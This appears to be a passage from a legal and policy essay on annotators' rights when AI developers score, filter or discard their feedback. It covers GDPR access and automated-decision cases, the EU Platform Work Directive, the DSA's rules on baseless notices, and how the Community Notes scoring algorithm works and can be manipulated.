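The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. The leading case on assessments of people is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered an accountancy exam.

Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and then asked the institute that ran it for all the data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but not his exam script. Ireland's data protection commissioner declined to investigate, saying that exam scripts generally aren't personal data. The CJEU disagreed, holding that information, including opinions and assessments, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect connects it to them. Nowak's answers showed what he knew, the institute collected them to judge him, and the result could affect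 his career. The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data for the same reasons, and they were also the examiner's personal data.

A quality score closely resembles an examiner's comment. When a vendor records that Ruth got seven out of ten gold questions right, or MACE estimates her competence at 0.69, the score is an assessment of her, and she can lose work because of it. This is still true if she is recorded as "annotator 231", as long as somebody can match the number to her name. The CJEU considered it irrelevant whether Nowak's examiner knew whose script he was marking, because the institute knew.

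It is less clear whether Ruth's answers are personal data. Her answer to a gold question is like an exam answer because the question tests her, but a developer collects ordinary preferences to find out which refusal people like. The CJEU contrasted exams with representative surveys, which seek information "independent of that person", and a developer could argue that Ruth's vote is like a survey response. That argument is weaker if the vendor also uses her votes to calculate how often she agrees with others. The court went further in 2025, in a dispute over comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, when it held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. That ruling seems to cover Ruth's preference for the apology, at least while a company stores it under her name or number.

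But under the 2025 judgment, coded comments may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying who wrote them. A developer that receives only "annotator 231" could argue in its defence that it is such a recipient. Ruth would then have to ask the vendor, which knows who she is but may not know what the developer did with her vote.

Her best reply would be that the developer is a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company can be a controller without seeing the data. If the developer sets the tasks and the standard for accepting the work, it is probably responsible for the vendor's records too, alone or jointly. A user's thumbs-down is also personal data while it remains attached to the user's account. Once a company permanently separates it from the user's identity, the user can no longer ask for it.

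### Asking for a copy

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ruth can ask for a copy of her data, including her ratings, her scores and any comments reviewers wrote about her. If the company keeps a discard log, it should probably also give her the entry about her judgement. The company normally has a month to reply, or three for a complicated request.

The CJEU said that the right doesn't extend to the exam questions themselves, so a vendor could disclose Ruth's answers and her mark while keeping its gold questions secret. That would protect the test but tell her little about her mistakes. The CJEU also said that an exam body normally no longer needs identifiable scripts once nobody can challenge the result. A company that follows this reasoning will delete the evidence soon after the deadline for complaints, so Ruth has to request it in time.

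Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, tested the right of access with five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. Three wrote to Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company, and two to Sama, an American company with a Dutch office. Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR, but they sent some of the data after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations.

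The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance at first sent one worker only its data retention policy, and on another occasion it sent a broken link to a request form. It told one former worker that it had deleted records such as performance reviews some time after the account closed. Sama sent fuller files, although one worker's file lacked a performance rating. Another worker's file showed a rating of 0 beside a pay rise of 1,400 Kenyan shillings, and she still did not know how Sama had measured her work.

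The missing records had affected the moderators' pay. The moderators told the researchers that their employers monitored them constantly but never gave them their scores or explained how they were calculated. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. Some workers said they had met their targets and received no bonus.

Five people are too few to represent an industry, and moderating posts differs from comparing chatbot answers. It is also unsettled whether performance reviews in Nairobi fall under the GDPR, which covers processing connected with a company's European establishment even if the processing happens elsewhere. A partial reply to a persistent worker doesn't establish that they do. Still, the study found a practical way for annotators outside Europe to get documents that their employers had never given them,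 though Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that many could do it without legal help.

Workers in Europe may also have data protection problems, according to complaints on which no regulator has ruled. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the owner of Outlier, on October 27, 2026, and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists three allegations: that Outlier tracks its workers with advertising tools, that it subjects them to repeated biometric identity checks, and that Scale AI did not answer their requests for their own data.

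Scale AI told the news site The Register that the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. None of the three allegations concerns discarded work, but the one about access is relevant because workers who can't obtain their files can't check whether their scores are right.

### Correcting a score or a reversed vote

The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. In Nowak's case, the CJEU explained that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. Exam answers are meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer isn't inaccurate data. Ruth therefore couldn't replace a wrong answer to a gold question with the right one. She could demand a correction if the vendor had lost some of her answers or mixed them up with another annotator's, since the CJEU gave similar errors as examples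 of inaccuracy.

A worker's position is weaker if the vendor's answer key is wrong. The CJEU said an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's evaluation correctly, but it didn't say a candidate could use data protection law to replace a bad evaluation with a better one. A worker who fails a gold question because she thinks a joke is harmful and the developer thinks it's harmless probably has to argue her case on some other basis.

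Ruth might have a stronger claim if a developer reversed her vote instead of discarding it. If the file under her number records that she preferred the short refusal, it attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold. The developer could answer that the field contains the best label for training and was never meant to describe her views. Keeping both the original and the changed label would avoid the dispute, and China's annotation standard already requires this for corrections. The argument appears to be untested in Europe.

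### When a score decides

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. Under the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must have safeguards. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

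In the case usually called SCHUFA, named after a German credit agency, a lender received negative information from the agency about a woman and then refused her a loan. The agency told the woman her score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be the decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. In almost all cases, a low score led the bank to refuse. A narrower reading would have left her without an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

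The same gap can arise between a developer and a vendor. Suppose a developer runs MACE on the work it receives and sends the vendor everyone's competence scores. The vendor suspends everybody below 0.7, including Ruth, who has 0.69. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the developer made the decision when it scored her, even though the vendor suspended her. The answer might differ if the vendor's staff read her work and often kept people with low scores. SCHUFA was about credit, and the CJEU didn't say how much reliance on a score is enough, so a court would still have to extend the reasoning to annotation.

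Article 22 may still apply to a vendor even if an employee approves every suspension. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said that people had reviewed its software's decisions, but the court found that these reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. The same reasoning would probably apply to an employee who approves a list of 50 suspended annotators without opening any of their work.

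The Ola case is the closest to annotation. The drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", among other things, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. Such a score is much like a vendor's estimate that an annotator is a spammer. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, reports that the court recognised the drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of systems for matching, pricing and fraud detection. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* adds that the companies couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain a decision.

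The drivers then had to make Uber comply. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023). Few annotators could afford to keep a case going that long without support from a union or campaign group.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions. The complaint came from 171 French drivers through a human rights group, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA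 fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the system.

Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, so the fine isn't final. The company strongly disagrees and says that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). If the decision stands, vendors should worry about it, because a filter that removes annotators for low agreement differs from Uber's system mainly in who supplies the ratings.

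### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

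The CJEU suggested explaining a result by telling the person how far different data would have changed it. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't a good enough explanation, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

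Suppose a vendor removed Ruth because her kappa, 0.47, was below its cut-off of 0.5. The vendor could explain the decision by telling her, "We compared your labels with the majority's on 100 chats. You flagged 25 that most people passed. If you had flagged only 22 of those, your score would have been 0.51 and you would still have an account." Sending her the formula for kappa would not explain the decision.

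With this information, Ruth could argue that her standard was reasonable and that the vendor had mistaken strictness for carelessness. She would also learn to keep her next job by flagging fewer chats than she thinks she should. A spammer could learn from it too. The vendor is right to worry about that, but under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment it would have to make its case for secrecy to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

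### Contractors removed for using AI

Article 22 offers much less protection when a person makes the decision. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do their work. Cox relied on internal documents and interviews with contractors, whose names he withheld because they weren't allowed to speak to the press.

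One document tells the people who check other contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because these "are not reliable". This is a sensible precaution, since such detectors can misjudge people writing in a second language. Reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and the document asks them to judge the overall pattern. It also says "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

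The contractors in Cox's article don't provide evidence of wrongful dismissals. One admitted using AI after losing interest in the work. Mercor, which employed two of his sources, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes experts once it confirms they have done this. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and a developer couldn't reasonably be expected to keep those votes.

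If a human reviewer really examined the work of an honest annotator who often uses dashes, the decision would fall outside Article 22, and she would lose the special right to an explanation of automated decisions. Replacing an unreliable detector with a careful person may therefore make mistakes less likely but leave the people affected by them with fewer rights.

An annotator whose feedback was discarded could still request a copy of her data. In Nowak, the court held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's note that an annotator "writes like a chatbot" is a similar comment. The company might refuse to reveal its detection methods, but it would need a better reason to withhold the note than that a human wrote it.

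### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several amendments that would affect these rights, in a proposal separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

One amendment to the GDPR would state that information isn't personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person. This would strengthen a developer's argument that it knows an annotator only as "annotator 231". Another would let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. Annotators who use their files as evidence in a pay dispute would probably face this objection often. Tighanimine and colleagues, whose method depends on access requests, report that companies already decide for themselves what counts as personal data.

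A third change, to Article 22, would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a vendor that could have asked an employee to look at Ruth's work will find it hard to argue that automation was necessary. The safeguards would remain, including the right to contest the decision. The Commission presented the changes as clarifications that would cut costs for business, and some companies do receive requests that have little to do with privacy. But all three changes would make a filter harder for annotators to challenge.

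### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) deals with the management of workers by software more directly than the GDPR does. It covers work done entirely online as well as work by drivers and couriers. Its rules on automated systems protect freelancers as well as employees, and they apply to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An Outlier annotator in Milan should therefore be covered, while one in Nairobi would not be.

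Under the directive, a platform has several duties that would help someone like Ruth:

- It must tell her by her first working day about the automated systems that monitor her or affect her work, including the main factors in their decisions and how much each one counts.
- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close her account.
- If software made or supported a decision to suspend her or refuse to pay for her work, the platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
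- If she asks for a review, it must send a precise and reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.

The platform must also correct a decision that infringed her rights, or compensate her if it can't. An especially useful improvement on the GDPR is that the directive's duty to give reasons applies even when software only supported a human decision. If a timing tool had flagged Ruth and a reviewer had then removed her, the platform would still have to give her reasons.

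Some evidence suggests that reviews are worthwhile. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The figures rely on workers' own accounts and include no comparison with human decisions. They also don't show how often annotation platforms suspend people by mistake, but an error rate anywhere near that high would justify a two-week review.

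EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, though few seemed likely to finish in time, and eight had not published a draft.

The delay matters because a directive generally can't bind a private company until a country has turned it into law. Of the four countries where noyb complained about Scale AI, only Italy was on that list. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, but a fine against France wouldn't help an annotator in Paris whose platform suspends her this month.

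The directive places its duties on the platform that organises the work, not on the developer that buys it, and later national laws won't necessarily fill this gap. A developer's filter matters under the directive only if the result comes back to the platform and affects the worker.

### Scores and working conditions in the United States

American annotators have no federal equivalent of either law. Most data workers in the CWA survey didn't find the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, and their other answers suggest that those metrics partly measure how the companies organise the work. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

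A low score in those conditions may be accurate but unfair. Annotators who take the time they need can miss their time targets, while those who hurry can fail the gold questions or trigger a speed filter. The moderators in the study by Tighanimine and colleagues described a similar conflict between speed and accuracy. Median pay in CWA's survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, so many of these workers can't easily afford to be suspended while someone checks the score.

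California goes further than most states. Its privacy law already gives workers, including contractors, the right to see and correct their data. From January 1, 2027, new rules will require many larger companies to explain significant decisions about work, including suspensions and pay, when software makes them with little or no human involvement. In many cases, companies will have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The new rules could help a Californian annotator whose platform removes her automatically, but they won't help if it only discards her feedback.

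### A deleted vote with no loss of pay

Suppose Ruth works in an EU country that has adopted the directive. Her rights then depend heavily on what happens to her.

| What happens | Copy of her data under the GDPR | Protection from automated decisions under the GDPR | Written reasons and review under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes her account over a low score | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a human should have decided |
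| Software refuses to pay for one task | Yes | Only if the loss affects her significantly | Yes |
| A reviewer removes her on suspicion of using AI | Yes, including the reviewer's comments | No, if the review was genuine | Only if software supported the decision |
| The developer reverses her vote after paying her | If the file still identifies her; perhaps a correction too | Probably not | Probably not |
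| The developer deletes or outvotes her judgement after paying her | Only what it still holds and can link to her | Probably not | Probably not |

In the last two cases, software has made a decision about her data without significantly affecting her. Her pay, score and next task don't change. She might care a great deal that the chatbot will now recommend a curt refusal, but so might any other user, and that isn't a decision about her under Article 22.

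The GDPR's rights mostly let people limit what a company does with their data. People who give feedback to an AI developer can object to some uses of it, withdraw their consent or ask for erasure, but no article gives them a right to have their opinions used. A developer that deletes their feedback could even say it is following the GDPR's rule against keeping more data than necessary.

The best remaining argument for an annotator whose feedback was discarded is that the GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly and transparently. If a developer told annotators that it wanted their own preferences and then kept only those that matched its reward model, it would at least have misled them about why it was collecting the data. A regulator could act on that without deciding whose refusal was better. However, the complaint would depend on what the developer had promised, so a developer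 could avoid it by promising annotators less.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the law this way. A large filter can discard millions of preference pairs, and giving each person a right to reasons would create a great deal of paperwork about decisions that mostly didn't matter. A person paid for an opinion also has no obvious right to have the buyer follow it. But by the same reasoning, nobody can complain when a filter discards most of one group's judgements, because each member has lost only a say in the outcome. A campaign group such as noyb can represent people under the GDPR, but only to enforce rights those people already have.

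The legal position changes if discarded votes count against the person who gave them. Suppose a committee of reward models contradicts 30 of Ruth's votes, the developer discards them and reports them to the vendor as errors, and the vendor suspends her for poor accuracy. The discarded votes have then contributed to her suspension, and she can ask how the companies reached that decision. The developer could avoid this by no longer reporting discarded votes to the vendor. That would protect Ruth's income but remove her only legal route to finding out why the developer discarded her votes.

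## Precedents from content moderation

Social media platforms also receive more feedback than they can use. People report posts they merely dislike, and some file reports to silence rivals, so platforms have long ignored reports from certain users. EU law now limits how they may do this and gives someone who reports an illegal post more protection than Ruth has when a developer discards a vote it has paid for.

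### Ignoring people who send baseless notices

The closest legal precedent is Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The act lets anyone notify a platform that a post is illegal, and the platform must decide what to do and tell the sender. Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who "frequently submit notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded", as quoted in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025). Like an annotator filter, this rule makes the platform ignore everything the person sends.

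The platform has to follow several rules when it does this:

- It must warn the person first. The DSA's introductory recitals add that the warning should give reasons and explain how to challenge the decision.
- It may suspend the person only for a "reasonable period of time".
- It must assess each case individually. It has to consider how many baseless notices the person sent, what share of their notices these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.
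- It must publish its policy, with examples of what it takes into account.
- It must report how many people it suspended.

Counting both the number and the share of baseless notices protects people who report a lot. A volunteer who sends 2,000 notices about scam advertisements and gets 40 wrong has made more mistakes than a neighbour who sends ten baseless ones, but the volunteer's error rate is only 2%, compared with 100% for the neighbour.

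The word "manifestly" matters even more. According to the recitals, a notice is manifestly unfounded if an ordinary person could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. Someone who reports a post as defamatory but is wrong on a difficult legal point hasn't misused the system. Many annotator filters make no such allowance for a defensible minority answer.

Article 23 still leaves platforms a lot of discretion, because it doesn't define "frequently" or set a maximum suspension. Platforms must report suspensions for baseless notices, baseless complaints and posting illegal content separately, and since 2026 they have had to use a common format. But these counts don't show how many notices a platform ignored as a result of the suspensions, or how many of those notices were correct. A platform that suspends 300 people could ignore 300 notices or 30,000.

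Article 23 also covers only suspensions, so it doesn't apply when a platform quietly moves someone's notices to the back of the queue. However, the DSA separately requires platforms to handle notices diligently and not arbitrarily.

### Trusted flaggers, human review and audits

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms and works accurately. Platforms must deal with a trusted flagger's notices first but don't have to agree with them. Trusted flaggers publish yearly reports, and a regulator can withdraw the status from one that sends too many inaccurate notices.

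AI developers also favour some people's feedback, but they choose the experts themselves and can give them more influence over the result as well as faster attention. Suppose 100 experts and 300 other annotators each judge the same number of answers. With equal weights, the others have 75% of the influence. If the developer triples the experts' weight, the others' share falls to 50%, even though nobody's work has been discarded. A developer may have good reasons for this, especially on medical or legal questions, but it should record them along with the weights.

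Under Article 20, people can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after its decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". People can use this procedure if the platform rejected their notice. It is less clear whether they can use it if the platform has stopped reading their notices, because the article doesn't expressly list that decision. The recitals say that a remedy should always be available, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rights by themselves.

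The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also pay for an independent audit every year under Article 37. The audit covers their duties under Article 23, so an outsider can check whether the company sent the warnings and considered each case. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### How Community Notes scores a note

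Article 23 deals with baseless reports but offers no method for handling reasonable disagreement. Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, has one. Contributors write short notes, and others rate them helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them.

The system originally used a form of majority rule, in which a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. X, then called Twitter, replaced this in early 2022, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe. The software now fits a model to all the ratings at once:

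predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user · f_note

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_user is how generous a rater is. The two f values place the rater and the note on a line, which the software works out entirely from who agrees with whom. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their f values is positive and the predicted rating rises. The remaining term, i_note, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and shared views. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a note passes the basic test for publication if i_note is above 0.4 and f_note is between −0.5 and 0.5.

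The software also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_note as for f_note. When either the note's quality or shared views could account for a high rating, it therefore tends to attribute the rating to shared views.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_user = 0), and the software has already placed 80 raters at +0.8 and 20 at −0.8.

| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Overall average | f_note | i_note | Shown? |
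|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases one side | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| Pleases both sides | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Only the 80 rate it | 1.00 | None | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.19 | No |

For the note that pleases one side, the equations are 0.2 + i_note + 0.8 · f_note = 0.9 for the large group and 0.2 + i_note − 0.8 · f_note = 0.1 for the small one. Adding them gives i_note = 0.3, which the penalties barely change with 100 ratings. When only the large group rates a note, many combinations of i_note and f_note fit, and the penalties make the software attribute most of the praise to shared views.

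An ordinary reward model has no f term, so it would learn the large group's taste. With the Community Notes formula, the 20 can keep a note they dislike from appearing, but they can't get their favourite note shown if the 80 dislike it, because that note would also score 0.30. A developer could use this method to find a refusal that nearly everyone accepts, but it wouldn't preserve the disagreement between people who want an apology and people who don't.

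### How Community Notes removes raters

The software then applies an annotator filter. It scores the notes once, checks how often each rater agreed with the results, and scores the notes again without those who agreed too seldom. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024 or earlier, gives the formula:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

A rater's score is the share of their valid ratings that matched the result, minus a penalty for each note they called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. Only ratings of notes that end up as "helpful" or "not helpful" are valid. The second round counts a person's ratings only if they have a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings. If Ruth matched the result on 14 notes out of 20, she would score 0.70 and stay. With 13 matches she would score 0.65, and the second round would ignore all her ratings.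 Rating one such abusive note as helpful would cut her score from 0.70 to 0.20.

Bertani and colleagues report that 12,813 people rated notes between March and September 2022, but only 2,171 remained after all the filters. Many of the others had probably just rated too few notes, and these figures don't show how many the software removed for disagreeing.

The main formula allows for different points of view, but the filter measures raters against the final result. Ruth could rate carefully and still fail the filter because her view is uncommon. Her ratings aren't notices of illegal content, so Article 23 wouldn't entitle her to a warning.

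### The notes that readers never see

Most Community Notes on X stay hidden. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that, in data up to June 2026, 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings. Some of the hidden notes are surely bad, but Truong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

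A note's chance of publication depends heavily on its subject. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, of which X had published 10.85%. It used keywords to sort about a fifth of the notes by topic. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams, 12.6% of those about Ukraine and Russia, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. People on opposing sides can agree on what is a scam more easily than on what is misleading about a war.

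A note's language also affects its chance of publication, mainly because some languages have few raters. X published only 7.76% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%, close to the overall figure. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate, at 9.29%. A rule that requires agreement between different people can therefore exclude a small group's notes even if the formula doesn't penalise that group. A developer that discards any judgement with too few confirming votes would probably have the same problem.

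The formula can also miss a real division between people. Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note a position on a second line, which improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. They interpret the first line as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of the notes in this group that divided people least on the second line, and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

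This doesn't prove that X should have published the second group. The current rule would still have hidden those notes, because their estimated helpfulness was low with either one line or two. But with only one line, the software can't record that people at one end of the second line found them helpful. MACE lost the same kind of information about Ruth when it treated her strict standard as inattention.

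Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without a small fraction of these highly active raters, it selected a substantially different set of notes. A developer that relies on a few prolific annotators should likewise test how its results change without some of them.

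It is less clear whether people give up when the system ignores their work. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) suggests that participation has stagnated partly because contributors rarely see any effect from their efforts. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes had scored just above or just below the 0.4 threshold, and found no clear evidence that publication made people more likely to write again.

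### When raters learn what passes

In September 2022, the platform began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual result. New contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how contributors' ratings changed.

The share of raters in the smaller of the two political camps fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their views matched a note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people began guessing what the majority would say.

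This explanation is hard to prove because other changes happened around the same time. Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022 and expanded access to the programme, and the standard for a helpful note loosened around then. It is still plausible, and paid annotators have a stronger reason to guess because their income may depend on agreement.

Bertani and colleagues found a similar convergence after the earlier switch from majority rule, but they interpret it more hopefully. Contributors' estimated positions became less divided into two camps, which may mean that people had begun to judge notes across political lines. However, the share of relationships between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated notes from after the switch as more helpful on average, though the difference could have been chance. This study couldn't rule out other causes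 either.

A researcher can't easily tell from the ratings alone whether people have become more open-minded or learned to hide their disagreement. A developer has the same problem when it announces an agreement threshold and agreement then rises. It could test for hidden disagreement by telling some annotators that certain tasks won't affect their score.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their usual generosity and point of view. The weight is 1/σ², where σ² is the average squared gap between a person's ratings and the model's predictions. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. In tests, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. However, predictable raters aren't necessarily careful, since someone who clicks the same answer every time without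 reading could also be fairly easy to predict.

### Facebook's secret scores

Facebook used to score users who reported false news, but did not tell them how it calculated the scores. In 2018 its product manager Tessa Lyons told The Washington Post that the company had begun predicting users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one, according to the South China Morning Post's version of the article, *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*. She said that people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with it or wanted to harm its publisher. The score was one signal among thousands and not a general judgment of anyone's character.

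Facebook confirmed that it had a process for identifying people who reported news indiscriminately, according to *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018). The process relied partly on how often someone reported stories that fact-checkers had verified. Facebook said it was "just plain wrong" to describe this process as an overall reputation score.

Facebook compared users with independent fact-checkers, which was a better test than comparing them with its own model. A person who repeatedly calls verified stories false is giving poor information, whatever her politics. But users didn't know the criteria, as CJR's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (2018) pointed out, so they couldn't tell whether Facebook had judged them fairly.

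Article 23 applies to notices about illegal content, and most false news is legal, so a platform could still give less weight to a user's reports of false news without warning the user. Article 23 usually wouldn't cover a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer either, because the user usually isn't alleging that anyone broke the law.

### Whether open rules help people cheat

People usually defend secrecy by arguing that users will game any rule they can read. Community Notes provides some support for this. According to its documentation, a rating counts towards a person's score only if they gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the result was known. X publishes the rating data after 48 hours, and without this restriction people could raise their scores by copying old results. X addressed the problem by adjusting the rule and delaying the data, without having to keep the formula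 secret.

Other attacks don't require knowing the formula. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy theorist who asked his more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours, and it lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but reporters found at least 20 other similar appeals from his channel and another.

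Truong and colleagues tested a more systematic attack by running X's algorithm on simulated ratings. Their "bad raters" marked down notes that they recognised as helpful. The filter removed most of these raters when they were fairly rare, but it failed once they made up about 12% of all raters and behaved badly every time, because they had shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge everyone. Every note that then appeared was unhelpful.

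Real raters may be less consistent than simulated ones, and X uses additional checks. But keeping the formula secret would have done little to stop this attack, because the bad raters only needed to recognise a good note. A filter that compares annotators with one another has the same weakness. If enough annotators always choose the longer answer, the filter will start removing the careful annotators.

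X's openness also helped Truong and colleagues find these problems. They used X's code because Meta and TikTok, which run similar systems, don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms. Meta's published rule is much like X's, but outsiders can't check how well it works.

Outsiders need older data to repeat an analysis, and even X does not always keep it public. Andreou and Sirivianos based their main analysis on data from June 14, 2026. By July 5, the June ratings were no longer available, and the public release was about a quarter of its former size after the same filtering.

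The best compromise for AI developers is probably to publish the criteria and keep the test items secret. Annotators could know that a developer checks factual accuracy, repeated answers and copied text without knowing which questions are tests. The DSA similarly requires platforms to publish examples of misuse, but not to reveal every signal that triggers a review.

### Suppressing bad reviews

US consumer law distinguishes filtering by quality from filtering by opinion. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited businesses from presenting the reviews on their sites as most or all of those submitted if they are withholding some for being negative. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated December 22, warns of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

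A business may still remove reviews that are abusive, clearly false or about another product, as long as it applies the same criteria to positive and negative ones. It may also remove a review that it reasonably believes is fake. According to FTC staff, sorting reviews by how helpful other customers found them isn't suppression, even if some negative reviews end up at the bottom.

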